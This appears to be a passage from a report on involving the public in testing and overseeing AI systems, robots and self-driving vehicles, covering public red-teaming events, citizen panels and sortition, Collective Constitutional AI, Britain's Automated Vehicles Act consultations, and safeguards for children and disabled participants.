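The languages testers speak can also affect which faults they find. In late 2024 Singapore's government and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together 54 people from nine Asian countries, many of them specialists in language or culture, to look for cultural stereotypes in four models. They wrote prompts in English and in their own languages, and most of the successful attacks were in the other languages. Each language's share of the successes depends on how many prompts people tried in it, so it isn't a failure rate. But a team that spoke only English could not have found the faults that appeared in other languages.

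In January 2024, election specialists tested how five leading models answered voters' questions and judged about half of the answers inaccurate. An engineer without their knowledge might have found many of those answers convincing. The organisers of that exercise and the one in Singapore chose testers for what they knew, whereas anyone at DEF CON could queue to take part. Choosing testers for their knowledge seems more promising when a company already knows which kind of fault worries it, while an open event is better suited to finding problems that nobody has thought of.

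Developers have disclosed little about what they did with the results. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reviews six exercises, the one at DEF CON and five that companies ran on their own models, and notes that companies don't disclose all their methods. At DEF CON the companies received the participants' findings, but outsiders can't trace a particular conversation to a later change in a model. Likewise, millions of people can press a chatbot's thumbs-down button without learning whether anybody retrained the model as a result.

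### Criticism of the public's role

Critics of public red-teaming accept that it can improve a model but object to the narrow role it gives the public. Participants supply examples of failure, and the developer turns those examples into data, rules and scores that it controls. Participants usually can't decide which questions the exercise covers, and they have no say in whether the company releases the model. Somebody at DEF CON who thought schools shouldn't use chatbots at all had no task under which to report that view. The critics want exercises in which people also discuss what AI systems are for and who should be held responsible for the harm they cause.

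The disagreement goes back to the 1920s, when the journalist Walter Lippmann thought that modern government had become too complicated for ordinary citizens to direct, and that experts should do most of the work. The philosopher John Dewey replied that experts who don't hear from the public can't know what it needs. He didn't expect citizens to carry out investigations, but he thought they could judge what the findings meant for them. In public red-teaming the roles are almost reversed, since members of the public investigate and the company judges what the findings mean.

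Discussing only safety can also leave out some harms. Red-teaming can show that a model insults people, but not that it has put an illustrator out of work or that a company trained it on her pictures without paying her. Artists have raised those complaints in other ways, including lawsuits and campaigns to ban AI images from websites where they share their work.

A community college student who took part in one competition liked the idea of making AI development fairer, but worried that companies were mainly collecting valuable data from people who didn't realise what they were giving away. At a community event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, in February 2024, one participant thought that most people in the room were beginners and that the organisers had given them too much too quickly. American law doesn't protect people who test models outside such events, even if they act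 in good faith, so a company can close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of service.

These objections are good reasons not to describe red-teaming as public consent or public control, but weaker reasons not to hold the exercises. A family that speaks Thai at home benefits if a developer removes a stereotype that the Singapore participants found, whether or not anyone asked the family about AI policy. Organisers could easily meet some of the objections by letting participants add tasks of their own, telling them beforehand who will receive their data, and requiring each company to reply in writing to the most serious findings.

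### Volunteers

People who volunteer to attack AI models differ from the people who use them. The attendees at DEF CON, a hacker conference, probably knew more about computers than most of the public. Like the people who turn up to a public hearing, they aren't a representative sample, but the faults they find are still real if others can reproduce them.

A panel chosen at random can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault appears only with a kind of speech, a disability or a job that 2% of the population has, a random panel of 12 people has a 78% chance of including nobody who would notice it (0.98^12). With 100 people, the chance is still 13%. Koenecke and her colleagues found the gap in speech recognition because they specifically looked for recordings of African American Vernacular English.

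Results also go out of date, as developers have released many newer models since the DEF CON event. Replaying the old conversations on a new model would be cheaper than inviting another 2,000 people, but the developer may already have trained the model to resist them.

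## Ways to include more people in designing and overseeing tests

The people who attacked chatbots at DEF CON joined after the organisers had set the tasks and decided what counted as success. Outsiders can join a test much earlier and stay involved once the product is on sale. *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (Matias and Price, 2025) describes five parts of an evaluation that members of the public can improve. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit directed by Megan Price, explains them briefly in *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025). The table applies them to a robotaxi test.

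| Part | What outsiders help with | Example in a robotaxi test |
|---|---|---|
| Equipoise | People who disagree commit to one test and accept its outcome | A fire department and a company agree beforehand how many blocked fire engines would halt an expansion |
| Measurement | Measuring what matters, not only what is easy to count | Wheelchair users ask for a count of cars that stop across dropped kerbs |
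| Explanation | Working out why the system behaved as it did | A road crew explains what its cones were meant to tell drivers |
| Inference | Spotting bias in the data behind a prediction | Residents point out that the company recorded no school-run traffic |
| Interpretation | Deciding what the findings mean | Bus passengers and officials discuss whether fewer crashes make up for slower buses |

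Matias and Price base their argument on earlier research and case studies, including their own. They did not compare results from the same evaluation run with and without the public, so their article shows how public involvement can improve a test, but not how often it does. The claim in an article on HRDAG's website that "the data are clear" is stronger than this kind of evidence supports.

### Choosing the question

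Outsiders have the most influence when they help choose the question, but they rarely get the chance. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) and the developers Kallina and colleagues interviewed both object that participation typically starts after somebody has defined the problem and the criteria for success.

Health researchers have gone further than most AI developers in asking people what they want from AI. In Tower Hamlets, a borough of east London, researchers used arts-based methods to put this question to people with several long-term illnesses. Most AI tools for such patients predict disease or future prescriptions. The residents were more interested in forecasting periods when they would be well, and in why people in some communities develop several illnesses so young. A tool could predict hospital admissions perfectly and pass its developer's test without answering either question.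 In *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets*, the researchers say they will use some of these priorities as research questions, though they are still working out how to build them into an algorithm.

Tests on the same topic can answer different questions. A drug trial can estimate what happens to everyone who receives a prescription, or only to those who keep taking the pills, and the two answers may differ a lot. Statisticians call the quantity a trial aims to estimate its estimand. *Starting a conversation about estimands with public partners involved in clinical trials* reports that a group of public partners unanimously wanted to help choose it, as long as someone explained the term. Similarly, the developer of a medical chatbot can test whether it gives the right answer to a well-written question, or whether a worried patient who describes her symptoms badly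 sees a doctor in time. Patients would probably choose the second test, which is harder and more expensive to run.

In October 2026 a committee of the London Assembly asked what problems Londoners want self-driving passenger services to solve. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, welcomed the question but said that local consent "works best when aligned with that national framework". Londoners can therefore debate the purpose of the service, but ministers write the standard the cars must meet.

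### Setting the pass mark

The British government commissioned six workshops in three places to ask members of the public about the safety standard for self-driving cars. The law requires the cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and the government wanted to know what people thought this meant. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, participants moderately supported the standard and liked it better once they understood that it was higher than that of an average driver. Many also found the phrase ambiguous. They described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and slowing down in bad weather, and seldom mentioned crash statistics.

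The department's draft principles follow that approach by listing behaviours. Most of the organisations and individuals who answered an earlier call for evidence had also described behaviours, so the workshops confirmed the approach but may not have caused it.

The public had less effect on how high the pass mark was set. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that 36.8% of survey respondents would use a self-driving car that was as safe as a careful and competent driver. The figure rose to 56.5% for a slightly safer car and to about three in four for a much safer one. Several respondents to the call for evidence also thought the standard was too low. The department kept it, arguing that a higher standard would delay the cars, go beyond the international rules and lack an agreed definition. These reasons are open to challenge, and most developers don't give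 such reasons for their pass marks.

One workshop participant and one respondent to the call for evidence suggested a numerical target instead, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department replied that early trials would be too small to show whether a car had met it. The arithmetic supports this, and it also shows how little California's 50,000 miles prove. If careful drivers have one injury crash per million miles, a company would need about three million miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars were safer. Fifty cars driving 20,000 miles a year each would take three years. However, the objection applies only to the decision before launch. The government must also report every year on how the cars perform, and a numerical target would suit that report once there are enough cars on the road.

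The people who help set the standard for AI models are usually experts. For *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, Google researchers paid nine specialists in fields such as law, housing and public education to review earlier tests of medical chatbots. Over two roundtable sessions, the specialists listed failures that the tests had missed, and the researchers adapted the group's list of harms into a scoring guide. The specialists influenced what counts as a bad answer, but the work doesn't give patients a threshold for how many bad answers are too many.

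### Collecting data and reading results

A Chicago project shows how volunteers can change how something is measured. The city's police department had published only its own summaries of complaints against officers. The Invisible Institute, a local journalism organisation, sued, and in 2020 a judge ordered the department to release the full text. The institute then recruited hundreds of volunteers to read the complaints in groups and sort them into categories. Data scientists trained a model on the volunteers' categories and used it to sort the rest. HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025) reports that the police summaries had often played down the complaints. Some that the volunteers classed as sexual assault or rape were summarised as something more routine, such as an improper search.

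HRDAG worked on the project, so it has an interest in calling it a success. The volunteers could also have made mistakes, and one way to check would be to measure how often two groups put the same complaint in the same category. But a model trained and tested on the police department's own summaries would have scored well and missed the assaults.

The volunteers also noticed how many people complained that the police had not responded when they reported somebody missing. Two journalists investigated, and their work won a Pulitzer Prize. Nobody had planned to measure this, so the volunteers could easily have missed it if they had only filled in boxes designed by somebody else.

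Outsiders can also join the committees that run a study. In a British study of software that assesses small growths on lung scans, a public representative has sat on the management group since the researchers conceived the study, and another sits on the steering committee. According to *Determining the impact of an artificial intelligence tool*, the study's published plan, people from across the country also commented on bias, recruitment and the design of the data to collect. A single committee member has no veto but can object before the researchers collect the data.

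Researchers don't always make clear how much influence the people they consulted had. *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, a 2026 trial of how to talk to surgical patients about AI, is unusually clear about this. Three advisers with experience as patients improved the wording of the materials, and a public group helped to interpret the results, but the report states that neither the advisers nor the group had authority over the design, the choice of outcomes or the analysis. A developer that says it consulted the community could add a similar statement to its system card in a few lines, so that readers would know how much influence those people had.

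### Watching the system in use

Outsiders often learn the most about a system after launch, when they have the least formal power. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when she found a delivery robot standing on the dropped kerb she needed to reach the pavement. She complained publicly, and the university paused the trial. The company, Starship, disputed part of her account. Ackerman had no official role in the test, and the pause depended on the university's goodwill and on how many people read her complaint.

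*An Evidence-Based Framework for Patient-Facing Artificial Intelligence Integration in the Emergency Department* proposes giving community partners the formal power to require a hospital to fix, pause or retire an AI tool. The hospital would show them a dashboard of figures on access and on differences in accuracy between groups, and send them reports in plain language. The paper does not describe a hospital that has done this. A hospital would have to decide in advance which figures justify a pause, because otherwise every dispute about a tool would also be about who may stop it.

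Involvement on this scale takes time. A team in Los Angeles spent three years working with the community to revise a questionnaire used to decide which homeless people get housing first. *AI-Augmented Prevention Science Needs Community-Engaged Prevention Science* describes two "moments of critical retreat", when the team had to step back before continuing, and says to expect them at almost any stage of such work. An AI company that releases a new model every few months could not wait three years, but it could keep a standing panel and consult it on each release.

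### What panels and dialogues have changed

British governments have held several public dialogues on self-driving vehicles, in which participants met more than once and had time to learn about the subject.

| Exercise | Who took part | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Future Roads dialogue, Britain, 2018 | 99 people, three workshops over 2.5 days | Described likely public reactions to four road technologies |
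| Dialogue on self-driving vehicles, Britain, 2018 | Over 150 people in five places, three workshops each | Described which uses people found acceptable |
| Citizens' debates on driverless mobility, 2019 | Residents of cities in Europe, North America and Singapore | Gave advice to public authorities and companies |
| Collective Constitutional AI, United States, 2023 | About 1,000 people online | Added a principle to the rules for a commercial AI model |
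| "Careful and competent" workshops, Britain | Six workshops in three places | Supported the use of behaviours in the draft safety principles |

Kantar Public's *Future roads public dialogue* (2018) and Traverse's *CAV public acceptability dialogue* report on the first two. Participants in the second attended an evening meeting, a full day that included experience of a self-driving vehicle, and a half-day on problems and solutions. People who have been in the vehicle can give more informed answers than people who have only read about it, though a smooth demonstration may also win them over. Neither dialogue asked participants to decide how to test a car, and nor did the 2019 debates that Missions Publiques, a French organisation, ran in different countries. The results are useful evidence of what people want, but no regulator had promised to act on them.

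For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic worked with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements and could add their own, contributing 1,127 in total. The organisers turned the statements with wide support into a set of principles, and about half of the ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own principles. Anthropic then trained one small model on each set. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other in nine social categories and did about as well at language and mathematics.

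In March 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights, drawn from this research, to the rules it used for its Claude 3 models. The research therefore changed a decision, although Anthropic chose which idea to adopt. Participants also had no say in how Anthropic tested the two models, because it used existing benchmarks.

No citizens' panel appears to have chosen the tests or the pass mark for one of the most capable AI models. The closest recent examples in Britain are advisory. A small public panel advised researchers in the Public Voices in AI programme in 2024 and 2025 but had no power over AI developers. Some of its members had earlier joined a People's Panel organised alongside the government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. In Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025), panel members describe what they learned and argue that ordinary people's experience should be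 central to how companies build AI.

Ordinary written consultations have changed tests more directly. Around 2021 the British government consulted on a system that keeps a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's help. After reading the replies, it amended its tests for deciding whether such a car counts as self-driving, according to the UK government's *Safe use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)*. In April 2026, after another consultation, it made one change to its permit rules for self-driving taxis and buses. The Department for Transport may now share more kinds of information with emergency services, so that crews know how to deal with the vehicles, according to its *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026).

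These consultations changed decisions because officials held them while drafting a specific rule. Respondents to such consultations are often organisations with staff to write replies, whereas the dialogues included a much wider range of people but seldom took place alongside a decision. Officials could combine the two by holding a panel while they draft a rule and publishing a reply to each of its recommendations.

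### Recruiting a panel

Choosing people by lottery stops organisers from picking their friends, but it often leaves out small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random panel of 40 will include none of its members about 45% of the time (0.98^40), and a panel of 150 will include none about 5% of the time (0.98^150). The larger panel would have three members of the group on average, but about one time in five it would have one or none.

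These figures assume that everyone invited accepts, but most people decline. The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households and heard back from fewer than 2,000 people. If members of a small group are half as likely as others to reply, they make up only about 1% of the volunteers, and a random panel of 40 drawn from those volunteers will include none of them about two-thirds of the time.

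Sortition usually deals with this through quotas. Organisers ask volunteers about characteristics such as their age, sex, education and whether they have a disability, and then hold the lottery within each category. For example, if 1,700 people volunteer for a panel of 40 and 34 of them use a wheelchair, the organisers can make sure the panel includes wheelchair users by drawing four names at random from those 34 and the other 36 from everyone else.

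A quota of four seats out of 40 gives wheelchair users 10% of the votes although they are only 2% of the volunteers, so the organisers should report their votes separately or give them less weight in the total. Ten groups with quotas of four seats each would also fill the whole panel, unless some members belong to several groups, as an older woman who uses a wheelchair does.

Four panel members from a group are better than one because people in the same group differ. Suppose that a delivery robot causes trouble for 30% of wheelchair users, perhaps those with wider chairs. A panel with one wheelchair user would have a 70% chance of including none who had met the problem. With four, that chance falls to 24%, and with eight, to 6%. Young Black raters in Rastogi and colleagues' study agreed with one another only a little more than with other people. A lone member may also find it hard to contradict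 39 others, and nobody elected her to represent wheelchair users.

Organisers can ask a disabled participant about her own experience, then check how common it is by other means, such as a survey or a separate meeting with a disabled people's organisation. They shouldn't ask her what disabled people think.

### Children in robot trials

Children can help design robots as well as try out finished ones. Allison Druin, a computer scientist who designed technology with children, described four roles for them in 2002: user, tester, informant and design partner. A tester tries a prototype and shows where it fails. A design partner works with adults from the start, often by drawing or building models from craft materials, which suits children who find it hard to explain an idea in words. Most of the influence children have over the question a test addresses and its pass mark depends on their being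 design partners.

Researchers have to be careful about how they ask children for their opinions of robots. In 2018 Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues asked children aged seven to nine to compare the lengths of lines. The children got 87% right when they were alone, but 75% when three small robots gave wrong answers first, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. Adults did not give in to the robots. An interviewer who asks a child whether she likes a robot while it sits next to her may learn little. It would be better to talk to her in another room and have someone who didn't build the robot ask the questions.

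Besides a parent's permission, researchers normally need the child's own agreement, called assent. A child may find it hard to withdraw it during a session with a friendly machine. Peter Kahn and colleagues had 90 children aged nine to 15 play with a humanoid robot for about 15 minutes, and most came to believe that it had feelings and that they could trust it with secrets. Before such a trial, somebody should tell the child that the robot records what she says, and explain who will hear it. She also needs an easy way to stop without telling the robot, such as holding up a card to an adult.

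Virtual reality lets researchers test how children respond to self-driving cars, with no risk to a child who steps out too early. Shuchisnigdha Deb and colleagues used it to compare how children and adults react to a self-driving car's signals as they cross a road. Researchers can also repeat the same situation for every child. But children may be bolder when they know that the car isn't real, so the results are better for comparing signals than for estimating crashes.

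Paying children a large sum could lead a parent to push a reluctant child into taking part. A small voucher for the child, promised in advance and given even if she stops early, avoids most of this risk.

### Older and disabled people in robot trials

Laboratories usually lack the rugs, narrow doors and visitors found in older people's homes. Markus Bajones and colleagues placed a mobile robot called Hobbit in the homes of 16 people aged 75 or over for several weeks. Participants used it every day and rated most of its functions as working well. The researchers also found problems they could see only in real homes, such as people misunderstanding what the robot was doing when they used it without a script. A group of 16 volunteers can't show what most older people would think, but it was enough to find faults.

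Some test participants can't fill in a questionnaire. In 2017 Wendy Moyle and colleagues published a trial of PARO, a robot seal, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some residents had the robot, some had the same toy with its robotic features switched off, and the rest had their usual care. When the researchers scored behaviour from video, residents with the robot seemed less agitated than those with usual care, but a standard rating scale for agitation showed no difference between the groups. The measure used partly determined whether the robot appeared to work. Families and care staff who know how a resident shows distress could help choose it.

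In England and Wales, when someone can't consent to research, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires researchers to consult a person who knows them. The researchers must also stop if the participant seems to object, even if the family agreed. A robot trial therefore needs staff who can tell when someone who no longer speaks is objecting, for example by turning away or pushing the machine.

Blind people have helped to write requirements for robots. In 2016, Shiri Azenkot, Catherine Feng and Maya Cakmak held design sessions on robots that guide blind people through large buildings. They worked with three designers, two of whom had visual impairments, and five other people with visual impairments. The group specified how such a robot should behave, and a maker could turn each specification into a test. This gave the participants more say than trying a finished robot would have, because they could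 decide what it means to guide someone well.

People Powered's guide *Testing the AI* recommends paying people from the community to test a tool, and notes that inviting them early may reveal that it doesn't work in their language. Britain's main funder of health research suggests paying public contributors about £25 an hour or £150 a day. At the daily rate, 40 people for two and a half days would cost £15,000 in fees, a small part of the cost of developing a robot. Disabled people may have extra costs when they take part, such as an accessible taxi or an assistant's wages, and organisers should pay these separately from the fee. Payment can reduce some people's welfare benefits, so organisers should explain this before anyone signs up.

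Including participants does not guarantee that a study will examine the right things. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools*, a 2026 review of studies in cancer care, found that most studies measured whether people found the tools usable and acceptable. Few measured fairness, accountability or trust, although participants had helped develop the tools. Participants rarely had a say in the data used to train or check the systems, so they could not test the systems for bias.

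### The Participation Ledger

Someone who raises a concern at a workshop usually can't find out what happened to it, and a later version of the system may bring the problem back. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Rashid Mushkani, 2026) proposes a record called the Participation Ledger to deal with both problems. In the paper's example, planners use an image generator to show residents what a new square might look like, and someone notices that its pictures leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs.

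1. The ledger stores her comment, along with what she agreed to and any payment.
2. The developers change the system and link the change to her comment.
3. They write a test, consisting of a set of prompts and a rule for scoring the pictures, and run it before and after the change.
4. They run the same test on every later version. If one fails, a representative of the community can ask for that function to be paused until a corrected version passes.

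Software engineers call this kind of check a regression test, and run thousands of them before releasing a program. The ledger lets residents add one. It also includes credits, which an organisation can turn into payment when someone's test catches a fault years later. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* compares this standard with the public records of four projects on cities and public space. Three projects clearly explained how they recruited people, only one stated what it paid them, and none fully linked contributions to changes.

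Nobody has yet used the ledger in a working public service. Mushkani checked that software can store and validate the records, not that the ledger gives people influence. He accepts that the power to pause works only inside an organisation that has agreed to it. A city that buys the image generator can write the power into the contract and refuse a version that fails, but it could not stop OpenAI from releasing a new ChatGPT.

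Developers could also weaken the ledger while following its rules. A developer in a hurry might write an easy test, so the person who raised the concern should approve it first. Developers who know the exact prompts can fix only the pictures those prompts produce, so an outside body could keep a second set of prompts to check for this. The records could expose people who complain about their employer or landlord, and Mushkani suggests using pseudonyms and limiting who can read the records. Organisations might also fill in every field without giving anybody more power.

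Some objections can't be turned into tests, such as the one families in Allegheny County raised about poverty. A ledger could still record their objection and show whether anyone answered it.

### The duty to consult in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives outside groups a say in how the government judges whether a car can drive itself safely. The transport secretary must consult organisations that represent businesses in the industry, road users and the cause of road safety before writing a statement of the principles for that judgement. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the statement, and the government can't authorise any self-driving car under the Act until the statement takes effect. Later revisions also require consultation, but they take effect after 40 days unless either House objects.

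Because of the last condition, a minister who skipped the consultation could not lawfully approve the first car, so companies that want a quick launch also have a reason to want a proper consultation. But the secretary chooses which organisations to consult, as long as they cover those three interests, and doesn't have to follow their advice. The Act doesn't name children or disabled people, who depend on a road users' organisation to speak for them.

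Calls for evidence can easily leave people out. In the first round, the Department for Transport received 80 replies to its 2025 call for evidence, from 65 organisations and 15 individuals, according to its summary of responses (2026). Eleven came from safety and road user groups, nine from insurers and seven from companies that make the vehicles or their technology. None came from an organisation that the department classed as a disability group, although some of the individuals or road user groups may have raised disabled people's concerns. The survey had 39 questions, which probably discouraged people without paid staff to answer them.

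The department opened a second consultation on its ten draft principles in June 2026. It invited anyone to reply and said they didn't need technical expertise. By then it had decided to propose the "careful and competent" standard, but it explained in writing why it had rejected a higher one. It kept a principle, supported by most respondents in the first round, that self-driving cars should not put any group of road users at disproportionately greater risk.

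Outsiders are still arguing about the wording of the draft safety standard for automated vehicles. The draft says the cars should interact safely with vulnerable road users, which includes "being considerate around" them. According to Clinch and Chamberlayne in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, lawyers at the firm Stewarts objected that this sounds weaker than the standard of a careful and competent driver. The lawyers also want cars to take active steps to reduce risk, not just "seek to" do so. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), the trade body techUK supports the standard and its use of behaviours over numerical targets, and asks the government to apply the principles flexibly.

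The consultation closed on 9 September, and in October techUK reported that the department was about to analyse the replies. Parliament must still vote on the final statement. Readers can then compare the final version with the draft to see whose objections changed the text, which they could not do with a safety framework that a company wrote in private.
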